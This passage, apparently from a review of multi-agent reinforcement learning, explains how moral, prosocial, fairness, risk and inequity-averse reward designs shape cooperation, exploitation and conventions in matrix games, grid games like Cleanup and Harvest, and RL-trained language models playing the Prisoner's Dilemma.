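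The bottom row is harder to explain. Those four partners always cooperate, so a selfish agent has a single best reply in each game. It earns 5 points instead of 4 by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. A selfish agent that had finished learning would therefore exploit these partners in every run of the Volunteer's Dilemma and in no run of the Stag Hunt. The observed rates, 56–57% and up to 43%, are both closer to 50%.

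The mixed results in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are probably due to unfinished learning. While its partner is still moving at random, a selfish agent in either game averages 3 points whether it cooperates or defects. It can't learn which move is better until its partner's behavior becomes more consistent, and by then it is trying fewer random moves itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a random partner averages 3 points and cooperating averages 2, so the agent can start learning to defect from the first round. With more rounds, selfish agents would probably exploit cooperative partners more often in the Volunteer's Dilemma and less often in the Stag Hunt. The 40% of runs with mutual cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma are therefore weak evidence that a selfish agent can be a safe partner there.

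The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents again cooperated with each other in every run of both games, and they never exploited anyone. Their motives are very different, but these games can't separate them because mutual cooperation always has the largest total payoff. The earlier version of Chicken would separate them, because its unequal outcome has a larger total than mutual cooperation (7 against 6). In that game, a utilitarian agent paired with a kindness agent should learn to take 5 points and leave its partner 2 to maximize the total.

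### The equality agent

The equality agent was the only moral type that the selfish agent could not exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its effective reward is 1 when the two moves match and 0.4 when they differ, so its best reply to a defector is to defect. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse agent, it gives no weight to its own payoff, so it has no preference between mutual cooperation at 3 points each and mutual defection at 2 points each.

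This indifference lowers both players' payoffs when two equality agents meet. They ended in mutual defection in 50% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 48% in the Stag Hunt and 40% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection pays each player 1 point, the lowest payoff available, but both agents receive their highest possible effective reward, so more training would give them no reason to change.

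The equality agent should have learned to match the cooperation of the four cooperative types, but it was still exploiting them in 15–20% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, it cooperated with them in 83% of runs and exploited them in 13%. More training helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues extended those runs to 50,000 rounds, after which the equality agent cooperated fully with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents.

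The equality agent learns slowly because it gains little at first from cooperating rather than defecting. If its partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns it 0.6 × (2q − 1) more reward than defecting. This difference is zero against a random partner (q = 0.5) and rises to 0.6 only as the partner stops making random moves. A utilitarian agent in the same game earns 1 more by cooperating in every round, whatever its partner does.

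Tennant and colleagues also added up three measures over all 10,000 rounds: the two agents' total payoff, the equality of their payoffs, and the payoff of whichever agent earned less. Pairs drawn from the four cooperative types scored best on all three. The equality agent did worse than every other moral type on equality, the one measure that exactly matches its own reward. Agents that cooperated produced equal payoffs as a by-product.

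The mixed agent was meant to combine the two virtues, but it behaved just like the kindness agent. The table of effective rewards shows that, with equal weights, it is better off cooperating with a defector than defecting in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would gain from defecting in return only if equality had more than 62.5% of the weight. This fits what Tennant and colleagues found when they varied the weights. Only a very high weight on equality made the agent more defensive, and it then also cooperated less.

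The same equality agent defects beside a selfish partner and, given time, cooperates beside a kind one, so an agent's motive alone is not enough to predict what it will do. *Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Liebana, Lozano Iglesias and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in a richer simulation inspired by the cooking game Overcooked. The agents are individualistic, competitive or cooperative, and the same attitude can lead to different policies depending on the attitudes of the others. These results are preliminary, and the abstract gives no figures.

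### When caring about a partner pays

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cares about a selfish partner gets a lower game reward for it. Some years before Tennant and colleagues' experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) showed in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that the same concern can raise the agent's own game reward in a Stag Hunt. They asked what a designer who controls only one of two agents should do to get both to hunt.

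In Peysakhovich and Lerer's game, two players who both hunt earn 2 each, and a player who forages always earns 1. A player who hunts alone gets a lower payoff, which they varied. If that payoff is −2, a selfish agent that thinks its partner will hunt with probability p expects to earn 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting, which is better than foraging only if p is above 3/4.

A prosocial agent, in their terms, learns from the average of its own reward and its partner's. Hunting alone is now worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 to it, up from −2, because the partner still gets 1 from foraging for mushrooms. Foraging while the partner hunts is also worth −0.5, down from 1, because the partner gets −2. Both changes favour hunting, so the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8.

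Two learners who both start below the threshold push each other away from hunting, and a lower threshold leaves fewer such starting points. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the basin of attraction of joint hunting, meaning the set of starting points that lead to it, grows as either player becomes more prosocial. When only one agent is prosocial, it is more willing to hunt, and its selfish partner then learns that hunting earns a higher reward.

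In simulations of this game with policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policies directly, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Neither one nor two guaranteed joint hunting, and the benefit depended on the penalty for hunting alone. Poor starting points remain a problem in more recent work. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that in its Stag Hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of starting points and a learning-aware method from 42.6%.

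With five players, the influence of a single prosocial agent depended on its position. Peysakhovich and Lerer had each agent in a network choose one move to play with all its neighbours. In a star, where four agents connect only to a fifth in the middle, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When every agent was connected to every other, one prosocial agent had little effect, since each selfish agent still faced three selfish neighbours. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort in the group sets the benefit for all and each player's effort is deducted from its own reward.

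Two grid games show that the agents also have to cooperate by chance before they can learn the value of cooperating. In the first, picking a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while picking a mature plant gives both agents 2. Agents moving at random often pick a mature plant, and once one agent has learned to wait, the other can easily follow. Making one agent prosocial was enough to help. In the second game, a stag chases whichever agent is nearer. Both agents gain 5 points if they step on it together, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. The agent being chased usually runs into the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away, and making only one agent prosocial helped little. Making both prosocial worked better because each then had a reason to help the other.

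These benefits require a partner that is still learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if the partner will not adapt, the designer's agent does better by being selfish, and that where greed is present, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent. Together with the results above, this means that the same prosocial motive can help or hurt the agent that has it. Against a selfish partner in Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian agent gets half the reward it would get by defecting. In a Stag Hunt, the utilitarian agent's willingness to cooperate first makes cooperation worthwhile for the other agent.

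### Moral rewards for language models

Unlike an agent that stores only eight numbers and starts with no knowledge, a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness and betrayal before it receives any reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and two co-authors tested whether rewards like those above could still shape such a model's behaviour. They used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The rewards included a utilitarian and a deontological one, and other copies of the model learned from the game's own payoffs for comparison.

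The model's opponent was either a fixed tit-for-tat program or a second language model that was also learning. Tit-for-tat is the easier test of a moral motive, because a patient selfish agent also has good reason to cooperate with it. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the team repeated it with five random seeds.

The moral rewards worked in the game itself. A model that had first learned a selfish strategy from the game's payoffs also unlearned it after the team switched it to a moral reward. The 2023 agents all began with empty tables, so they had no earlier training to unlearn. The team then tried the trained models on four other matrix games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over.

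The significance of this transfer is disputed. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains models to reason explicitly within a moral framework, argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to establish generalisation. In all of them, the model reads a short description of payoffs and picks one of two action labels. A model could do well by learning a habit about the labels or their order, without learning anything about the partner's welfare. Tabular agents don't have this problem because they don't read text. Tennant et al. examine the effect of label order and treat it as a caveat.

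*MoralReason* also objects that the training rewards only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. This is less of a problem for predicting who exploits whom, since the partner's payoff depends only on the choice. It matters more for predicting what the model will do in an unfamiliar game, where a model that cooperates from habit could act differently from one that weighs both players' payoffs.

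The evidence is better that the 2023 results on selfish agents extend to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models start out inclined to cooperate, but that standard reinforcement learning on their own rewards makes them opportunistic and able to exploit even advanced models. A language model that has learned to cooperate unconditionally would be easy for such a partner to exploit, as the kindness agent was.

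## What happens when agents need to coordinate but want different outcomes?

In the pairs so far, conflict came from how much weight each agent gave to its own reward, its partner's reward or a rule. Agents can also conflict because they have different tastes, even when neither is more selfish than the other. Suppose two agents can meet at place A or place B. If they meet at A, the first earns 3 and the second earns 2. These rewards are swapped if they meet at B, and both agents earn 0 if they go to different places. Game theorists call this the "Battle of the Sexes" or "Bach or Stravinsky".

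Neither agent gains by leaving a meeting, so meeting at A and meeting at B are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise. The second agent is indifferent between the two places when the first goes to A with a probability p such that 2p = 3(1 − p), which gives p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the second agent goes to B with probability 3/5. They then meet 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, and each averages 1.2. Either agent would get 2 by always yielding to a partner that insisted on its own favourite place, and both would average 2.5 by taking turns.

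Agents that care more about their partners can still fail to coordinate. Two pure altruists, each with an SVO of 90°, would each prefer the other's favourite meeting place, so they would face the same conflict with the roles reversed. Two agents at 45° would be equally happy to meet at either place, but they would still have to pick the same one.

An agent that insists on its favourite outcome can get it, leaving its partner with the outcome the partner likes less. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, ran this game with the same payoffs. Some of their agents were Q-learners. Others did not learn and stood for people who know the payoffs. These agents assumed that the partner would give its best reply to whatever they did, so they always chose their own favourite. In the one-off game, they got it against every kind of learner, since the learner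 could earn 2 by going along or 0 by refusing. When two of these stubborn agents played each other, they never chose the same option, and both earned 0.

When the learners could remember the last two rounds, some pairs went to each place half the time. That frequency is consistent with perfect turn-taking, which earns each agent 2.5 on average, but also with each agent choosing independently at random, which earns 1.25. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that such averages can hide a lack of turn-taking. In its game, several agents compete for a single prize and a tie earns little or nothing, so the group does best if its members take turns winning. Five independent Q-learners earned almost equal rewards, with a fairness score of 0.96 out of 1. But on a measure of turn-taking where perfect rotation scores 1, they scored 0.06, while agents moving at random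 scored 0.24.

The learners did worse than random at every group size from two to ten, even when they could observe who had won last time. Papadopoulos and colleagues' main explanation is that an agent that lets another win is rewarded for it only several episodes later, too late to connect the two events. They tested mostly simple Q-learners, though a neural-network version did no better with three agents.

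### A convention among 24 learners

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies the same conflict in a much larger group. Its grid world has 24 independent learners and 685 berry plants in five colours, with equal numbers of each colour at the start. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In the default setting, each of four colours is the favourite of six agents, and no agent favours the fifth.

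Agents can recolour unripe berries, which Köster and colleagues call planting. The more plants share a colour, the faster that colour ripens, so everyone can eat more if the whole field becomes a monoculture of one colour, but each group would prefer its own colour. Agents can also zap one another, which removes the target for 200 of an episode's 8,000 steps.

Köster and colleagues proved that every monoculture is an equilibrium if tastes are not too strong and one agent can change only a small part of the field. An agent that replants in its favourite colour then loses more from slower ripening than it gains from the better berries. In the experiments, when the field started all yellow, four groups with different tastes left it alone and ate as many berries as a population that all preferred yellow. Even a population that all preferred red did not convert a yellow field, so agents can get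 stuck with a convention that none of them would have chosen.

Creating a monoculture from a mixed field was much harder, for two reasons. The first was free-riding. Even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour, they stopped contributing once about 58% of the plants were that colour. Everyone would have gained from more planting, but each agent did better by eating while others planted.

The second was a start-up problem. With four equal groups, an agent that planted its own colour would probably waste its effort, because too few others were planting that colour. Agents in these populations zapped each other more and ate less than agents in populations with a single taste. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), which uses a version of the same game, relates the two problems to the two motives for defecting in social dilemmas. Early in learning, agents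 defect out of fear that too few others will contribute, and later they defect out of greed.

Köster and colleagues then varied what might help a group get its colour established:

- **Group size.** Agents planted very little of the commonest colour until the largest group passed a certain size. Above that size, planting rose quickly to the point where free-riding stopped it. A large group was necessary for high rewards but did not guarantee them.
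- **Strength of taste.** With 16 agents in one group and 8 in another, the smaller group could shift the field towards its colour if its members earned far more from their favourite berry. Differences in strength within a group did not help. Groups whose members all earned 3 from their favourite generally did better than groups whose members earned between 2 and 5, although Köster and colleagues had expected a few enthusiasts to lead the way.
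- **Salience.** With four equal groups, making one colour brighter determined which colour spread. The brighter berries paid no more than before, so this convention came from how the agents' networks process images and not from what the agents preferred.
- **Zapping.** Agents established a convention more thoroughly when they could not zap each other.

In longer runs, some agents switched from planting their favourite colour to planting another group's. The groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest preferred red. At first each group planted its own colour. Later the blue group switched to red, followed by the yellow group, and other random seeds gave similar results. Agents could benefit from this switch without being altruistic, because a mostly red field produces many more berries, even though each red berry is worth only 1 to a blue agent. Similarly, the agent that yields in the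 two-player game gets 2 instead of 1.2.

The 13 agents outside the red group bear most of the burden. They earn half as much reward per red berry as the other 11, and those that switched also spend time planting red when they could be eating. They still do better than they would with no convention, because any single-colour field is better for everyone than a mixed one.

The agents were also slow to change a convention. In one experiment, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew the 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the most common preference could change between episodes. The agents did not learn to adjust to the players present.

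### Different tastes about how to do a shared task

Differing tastes made the common good harder to reach in the berry game, but they can also help a team. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave every agent the same task reward, plus a private reward for acting in the way it preferred:

effective reward = α × task reward + (1 − α) × private reward

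They worked out when the best joint action for the task remains an equilibrium. Suppose an agent could gain g in private reward by departing from that action, at a cost of c in task reward. It has no reason to depart if

α > g / (g + c)

For example, if departing from the best joint action gains 1 point and loses 3, α must be above 1/4. The best joint action is an equilibrium if this condition holds for every agent and every possible departure. Agents can therefore give considerable weight to their own tastes while the best joint action remains an equilibrium. However, worse equilibria may also exist, and the condition does not determine which one the agents will learn.

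Private preferences improved performance in the experiments, although this analysis implies that they are at best harmless. In the first experiment, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and they received the task reward only at the end of an episode. Their private rewards came from existing strategies, three that could catch the prey and one that was random. Durugkar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of these preferences, and agents with only the task reward did not perform best.

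They then searched for good values of α, and the best they found were between 0.09 and 0.35, so every predator gave most of the weight to its private reward. The predators caught the prey in about 18 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest comparison method needed. In the second experiment, four agents each played one note of a chord. The best team had two agents with α near 1 and two with α of 0.69 and 0.49, and it scored more than three times as high as agents that learned only from the task.

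Much of this benefit may come from guidance. A private reward based on a competent way of hunting gives an agent feedback at every step, long before the task reward arrives, while a preference for red berries offers no such guidance. But guidance doesn't explain all of the benefit, because even agents with random preferences did better with an intermediate α than when they learned from the task reward alone. Durugkar and colleagues do not explain this gap between their theory and their results.

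### Conflicting ideas of a fair outcome

These teams had a shared reward that showed how well they were doing. Without one, even agents that both want a fair outcome can disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a lopsided version of the meeting game, in which the two agents get 4 and 1 if they meet at A, 2 each if they meet at B, and nothing if they fail to meet.

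| Agreement | Average payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always B | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin both can see | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

In the lopsided game, an agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs chooses A, one that maximises the smaller payoff chooses B, and one that maximises the product, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash, prefers the coin toss. All three standards are impartial, since none depends on which agent is which. Impartial agents therefore have no obvious compromise in this game, unlike in the original game, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 and they can settle on a coin toss worth 2.5 each.

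Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems independently. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the separately trained agents still cooperated. In the repeated lopsided game, performance fell slightly when both agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. In a more complex grid game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished the partner.

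The team then built agents that accept several standards and switch between them at random when a partner seems to be following a different one. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's standard, so the rigid agent gains the same advantage as the stubborn agent in the meeting game. The method also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, which separately built systems might not reveal.

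*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that the choice of fairness standard can also determine how an agent's attitude to risk affects its share. It compares two standards for dividing a pie between a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one. Suppose the risk-neutral agent values its share at the fraction of the pie it receives, and the risk-averse agent values its share at the square root of its fraction. Maximising the product of the two values gives the risk-neutral agent about 66.7% of the pie. Giving both agents the same fraction of the value they would each get from the whole pie reduces the risk-neutral agent's share to about 61.8%.

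The order of offers also affects how much each agent gets. If two risk-neutral agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie and have the same discount factor γ, the first to propose gets 1/(1 + γ) of it in equilibrium. That is two thirds when γ is 0.5 and just over half when γ is 0.99. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that no amount of training removes this advantage.

Agents can learn to make fair offers if their rewards favour fairness. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), one Q-learner proposes a division and another responds, and each keeps separate estimates for payoff and fairness. With a weight of 0.5 on fairness, proposers stopped making low offers. The fair offer was defined in advance, so the experiment does not test what happens when agents disagree about fairness.

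### Different attitudes to risk

Attitudes to risk can also change whether agents contribute to a common fund. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, studied a game in which each agent has 4 coins and either contributes them all or keeps them. The fund multiplies the contributions by f and divides the result equally. The agents learn from

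effective reward = (return from the fund)^β + coins kept

Orzan and colleagues call an agent risk-averse if β is below 1 and risk-seeking if β is above 1. With two agents and f = 1.5, the effective rewards are:

| β | Both contribute | Contribute alone | Keep while the other contributes | Both keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 5.73 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 9 | 13 | 4 |

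At β = 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At β = 2, contributing is better whatever the other agent does. At β = 0.5, keeping the coins is better, and both agents prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

These changes occur even though the table involves no uncertainty. Orzan and colleagues also apply the exponent to average returns, so a steady return and a variable one with the same average are worth the same. β therefore has more to do with how much an agent values the common fund than with how it feels about risk. The effect of β also depends on the units. If the same endowment counted as 1 instead of 4, two agents with β = 2 would be playing a Stag Hunt, and mutual defection would be an equilibrium again.

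In the learning experiments, Orzan and colleagues trained 20 agents, drawing four at a time to play ten rounds with f between 0.5 and 6.5. When β was 1 for every agent, they learned to contribute if f was above 4, where each agent gets back more than it puts in, and to keep their coins if f was below 1. When β was 0.5 for every agent, they mostly kept their coins in every game. When β was 2 or more, they contributed much more often, sometimes even at f = 0.5. If all four contribute in that game, each gives up 4 coins and gets back 2, halving its game reward. Its effective reward stays at 4 when β is 2 and rises above 4 when β is higher.

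Orzan and colleagues created mixed populations by drawing each agent's β from a normal distribution centred on 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the agents no longer settled on cooperation even at f = 6.5, where contributing is the better choice for a risk-neutral agent. Wider distributions produced more cooperation in every game, probably because raising the exponent β adds more to the value of a return than lowering it by the same amount subtracts. For a return of 6, raising β from 1 to 2 adds 30, while lowering it from 1 to 0 subtracts only 5. The increase in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that diversity itself helps.

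Uncertainty about f increased contributions in games where keeping the coins paid better, but it made no difference in mixed populations when contributing paid better. Populations with β = 0.5 kept defecting either way. Each agent learned a single policy for the whole range of games, so an agent with a noisy reading of f could mistake a game where contributing loses coins for one where contributing gains them. Agents trained only on games with low f would not have learned that contributing can pay, so uncertainty might not make them more cooperative.

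## Which motives protect a shared resource, and how many agents must have them?

A common fund pays out in the same round that agents contribute, but the river in Cleanup and the orchard in Harvest respond more slowly to what agents do. Hughes and colleagues tested whether guilt (disliking being ahead) or envy (disliking being behind) could protect these resources. They trained five independent actor-critic learners in each game, gave some or all of them one of these preferences, and let them fine each other. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

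### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

When all five agents in Cleanup had guilt, the group collected far more apples than a selfish group, and two of the agents did most of the cleaning. Guilt improved the harvest without fines, but only when a large share of the group had it, and envy did not help.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt in all five agents brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent was enough to bring a much larger one. It fined the agents that overate, and they learned to hold back.

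The numbers differ because a guilty agent restrains only itself, while an envious agent with a fining beam can make overeating less rewarding for everyone else. With an envy weight of 5 in a group of five, an agent loses 1.25 points per step for each point by which another agent's recent rewards exceed its own. Suppose one agent is 10 points ahead and the other three are level with the envious agent. The envious agent then loses 12.5 points at every step until the lead fades. Fining the leader 50 points removes that penalty. The envious agent gives up 1 point to impose the fine, which puts it 1 point behind the other three and adds an envy penalty of 3.75 points per step, but it still loses less than it would without the fine. A selfish agent would give up the 1 point and get nothing immediate in return.

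Each fine in this kind of enforcement takes 51 points from the group, as many as the group gains from 51 apples. Envious groups in Harvest ate many more apples than selfish ones, but they lost so many points to fines that Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient".

Envy can also fail completely. Mohamed and colleagues used PPO to train seven agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse preference in a similar orchard game. Selfish agents earned a total of 211 points per episode, while the inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, which is possible only if they fired at one another. That average is very imprecise, because the runs varied so much that its 95% interval extends 4,576 points either side. But the result does show that having one envious agent among four selfish ones is very different from having a group in which every agent has a reason to fine whoever is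 ahead.

### A penalty that arrives on time

Selfish agents struggle to learn that an orchard is bare because of apples they ate long before. Inequity aversion avoids this problem by penalising an agent at the time of the harmful act. An agent that stays in the field while others clean soon has more reward than they do, and guilt immediately lowers its effective reward. In Harvest the penalty is less direct. An agent that overeats leaves an envious agent with less, and the envious agent fines it while the overeating is still going on.

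To test this explanation, Hughes and colleagues kept the preferences but delayed the guilt and envy penalties. Delayed guilt no longer improved the group's results in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making cooperation easier to learn, because a short delay should have made little difference if the preferences worked only by making defection less profitable overall.

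### Why guilt suits contribution and envy suits restraint

Hughes and colleagues use Schelling diagrams to explain why each preference works in one game and not the other, since timing does not explain it. The diagrams show the short-term payoffs, before any damage to the resource has had an effect. For example, suppose defecting gives an immediate reward of 2 and cooperating gives 1. If a share s of a large group cooperates, the average reward is 2 − s. A defector then gets s more than the average, and a cooperator gets 1 − s less.

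With a guilt weight of 2, defecting is worth 2 − 2s. Cooperating is still worth 1, because a cooperator is never ahead.

Envy alone would make matters worse, since it lowers the effective reward of cooperators. It helps only if it leads to fines that fall mainly on defectors. Suppose that, for each point by which cooperators trail the average, envy lowers a cooperator's effective reward by 1 point and fines lower a defector's by 3. A cooperator's effective reward is then 1 − (1 − s) = s, and a defector's is 2 − 3(1 − s) = 3s − 1.

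| Share who cooperate | Guilt: cooperate | Guilt: defect | Envy and fines: cooperate | Envy and fines: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Guilt can sustain cooperation once more than half the group cooperates, because cooperating is then the better choice, but it does not lead a group of defectors to cooperate. Envy combined with fines can start cooperation, because it makes cooperating the better choice when few agents do so, though some agents will still defect once half the group is cooperating.

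Hughes and colleagues argue that the motive that works in each game depends on what agents learn first. In Cleanup, early training produces several agents that clean, and guilt can keep them cleaning. In Harvest, agents first learn to overeat, so there is no cooperation for guilt to sustain, and the group needs enforcement.

They also suggest that guilt gives a clearer signal in Cleanup, where a guilty agent can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that gives the others more to eat. In Harvest, a guilty agent's lead over the others depends on where the apples are, which changes too fast for the penalty to teach it restraint. Fines can teach an agent in Harvest not to eat a particular apple, but in Cleanup a fine for staying in the field does not make cleaning any more rewarding.

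The argument fits the results, but two of its steps are weak. First, it assumes that defectors receive most of the fines. Hughes and colleagues suggest reasons for this, such as envious agents avoiding each other for fear of retaliation, but the collapse in Mohamed and colleagues' orchard shows that it does not always happen. Second, the lines in the diagram cross only if the guilt weight is above 1. The experiments used 0.05, so the argument depends on penalties adding up over many steps.

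### Can others exploit a guilty agent?

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that cooperation required a whole population of them. This evidence is indirect, because cooperation in a mixed group could fail with or without exploitation. Selfish agents could exploit guilty ones that keep cleaning, or guilty agents could stop cleaning when others do not help, as guilty agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma protect themselves by defecting.

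A side experiment gives more direct evidence that guilt can make an agent give without getting anything back. Two agents were in separate rooms, and only one room had apples. The agent in that room could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other agent. Guilty agents pressed it, although this could only lower their own game reward. In another version, the poorer agent could destroy the richer one's uneaten apples. Envious agents did so, although they gained nothing from it.

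Guilt also offers less protection when one agent starts out better off. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give an example in which two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, the first-time offender's first:

| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
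|---|---|---|
| First-time offender cooperates | −1 and −6 | −3 and −5 |
| First-time offender defects | 0 and −8 | −2 and −7 |

The first-time offender serves less time than the repeat offender in every outcome, even when it cooperates and the other defects. If it has guilt, its reward falls for each year it is ahead. Cooperating with a defector leaves it 2 years ahead, for an effective reward of −3 − 2 × guilt, and defecting leaves it 5 years ahead, for −2 − 5 × guilt. It therefore cooperates with a defector when guilt is above 1/3, and the same threshold applies if the other cooperates. The repeat offender is never ahead, so guilt never affects its reward, and any envy gives it a further reason to defect. A preference for equality thus leads the first-time offender to cooperate while the repeat offender exploits it.

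Demir and colleagues address this by comparing where each agent's payoff falls within that agent's own range. Both prisoners then score 0.67 if they cooperate and 0.33 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 1 and the other scores 0. On this scale, a first-time offender with guilt above 1/3 still cooperates with a cooperator but defects against a defector. In grid games, where nobody knows the range in advance, they estimate it from the highest and lowest running totals so far. They report that agents with unequal opportunities learned to cooperate faster with this correction than with the original preferences.

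### Altruism raises effort and fairness divides it

Inequity aversion is a preference for equal rewards, without any wish for others to do well. Wei and colleagues separated these motives with their combined formula, in which raising a makes an agent more selfish and lowering p makes it more concerned with equality. They trained pairs of agents ten times in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

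| Preference | Runs with two cleaners | Runs with one cleaner | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness (a = 0.3) | 9 | 1 | 0.31 |

Agents that learned from the average of both rewards cleaned almost as much in total as those with altruism and fairness. But one agent did all the cleaning, and the pair earned 42% less. Combining the motives helped less in the normal version of the game, where both agents cleaned in six out of ten runs with the combined motives and three with inequity aversion.

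Wei and colleagues then varied each motive separately. Lowering the weight on an agent's own return from 0.9 to 0.1 increased total cleaning. At first it also spread the work more evenly, but when agents cared almost entirely about their partners, both the work and the rewards became very unequal. Lowering p made work and rewards more equal without changing total cleaning much.

In Harvest, altruism mattered much more. Less selfish pairs overate less, and with enough altruism their rewards no longer fell late in training. Fairness made little difference except at an extreme setting. Selfish agents in this game already earned nearly equal amounts, scoring 0.99 out of 1 for equality, so a fairness motive had little inequality to correct. This may also help explain why guilt did so little in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest. However, Wei and colleagues compared the preferences in Harvest with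 only one random seed, and mostly with two agents.

Mohamed and colleagues tested altruism in a larger orchard, with seven agents and eight seeds. Their benevolent agents added a share of the others' average running total to their own reward. Together they collected 657 points per episode without a policing agent, compared with 211 for selfish agents. But one agent received about 560 of those points, so altruism can protect an orchard and still leave most of the group with few apples. The inequality could not have been as stark in the pairs that Wei and colleagues tested.

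### Estimating what others receive

These preferences depend on comparing rewards, but outside a simulation, agents rarely have access to one another's rewards. Car manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to make their cars share objectives with other manufacturers' cars. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had agents estimate others' rewards from a learned model of their own.

In one version, they put the estimates into the usual preference formula, which changes the agent's effective reward. In the second, they left the reward alone and used the estimates to change how much credit each action gets. An actor-critic agent normally reinforces an action if things went better for it than it expected. In the second version, it also considers whether things went better for the others than it would have expected in their positions. An agent that strips a patch of apples lowers the prospects of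 everyone nearby, so it becomes less likely to do so again.

The table shows results for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight seeds.

| Preference | Others' rewards | Total reward | Lowest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | not used | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | observed | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | estimated | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolence | observed | 1,530 | 0 |
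| Benevolence, through credit for actions | estimated | 1,286 | 83 |

Agents can thus learn to maintain the river without seeing each other's rewards. The most productive group was also the most unequal, since its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. With inequity aversion and estimated rewards, the two lowest earners did about half of the cleaning, close to the 40% they would do under an equal split.

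Inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with the true ones, probably because only the agents with estimates also used a look-ahead, which counts the rewards each agent can still expect. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled those agents' total reward. Without it, cleaners seem to be far behind, and strong guilt, a heavy penalty for being ahead, becomes harmful. Agents with this penalty and observed rewards stopped eating altogether.

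The look-ahead was harmful when agents could see only a 15 by 15 window, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead with estimated rewards earned nothing, although their estimates remained accurate. The same agents collected 111 apples without the look-ahead. Adding it to agents that observed rewards also reduced their earnings to zero. Each agent had to judge another's prospects from a view of the map it might never have had itself, so it reacted to leads that the others did not have. Benevolent agents that used estimates to assign credit did not have this problem and collected about 1,280 apples.

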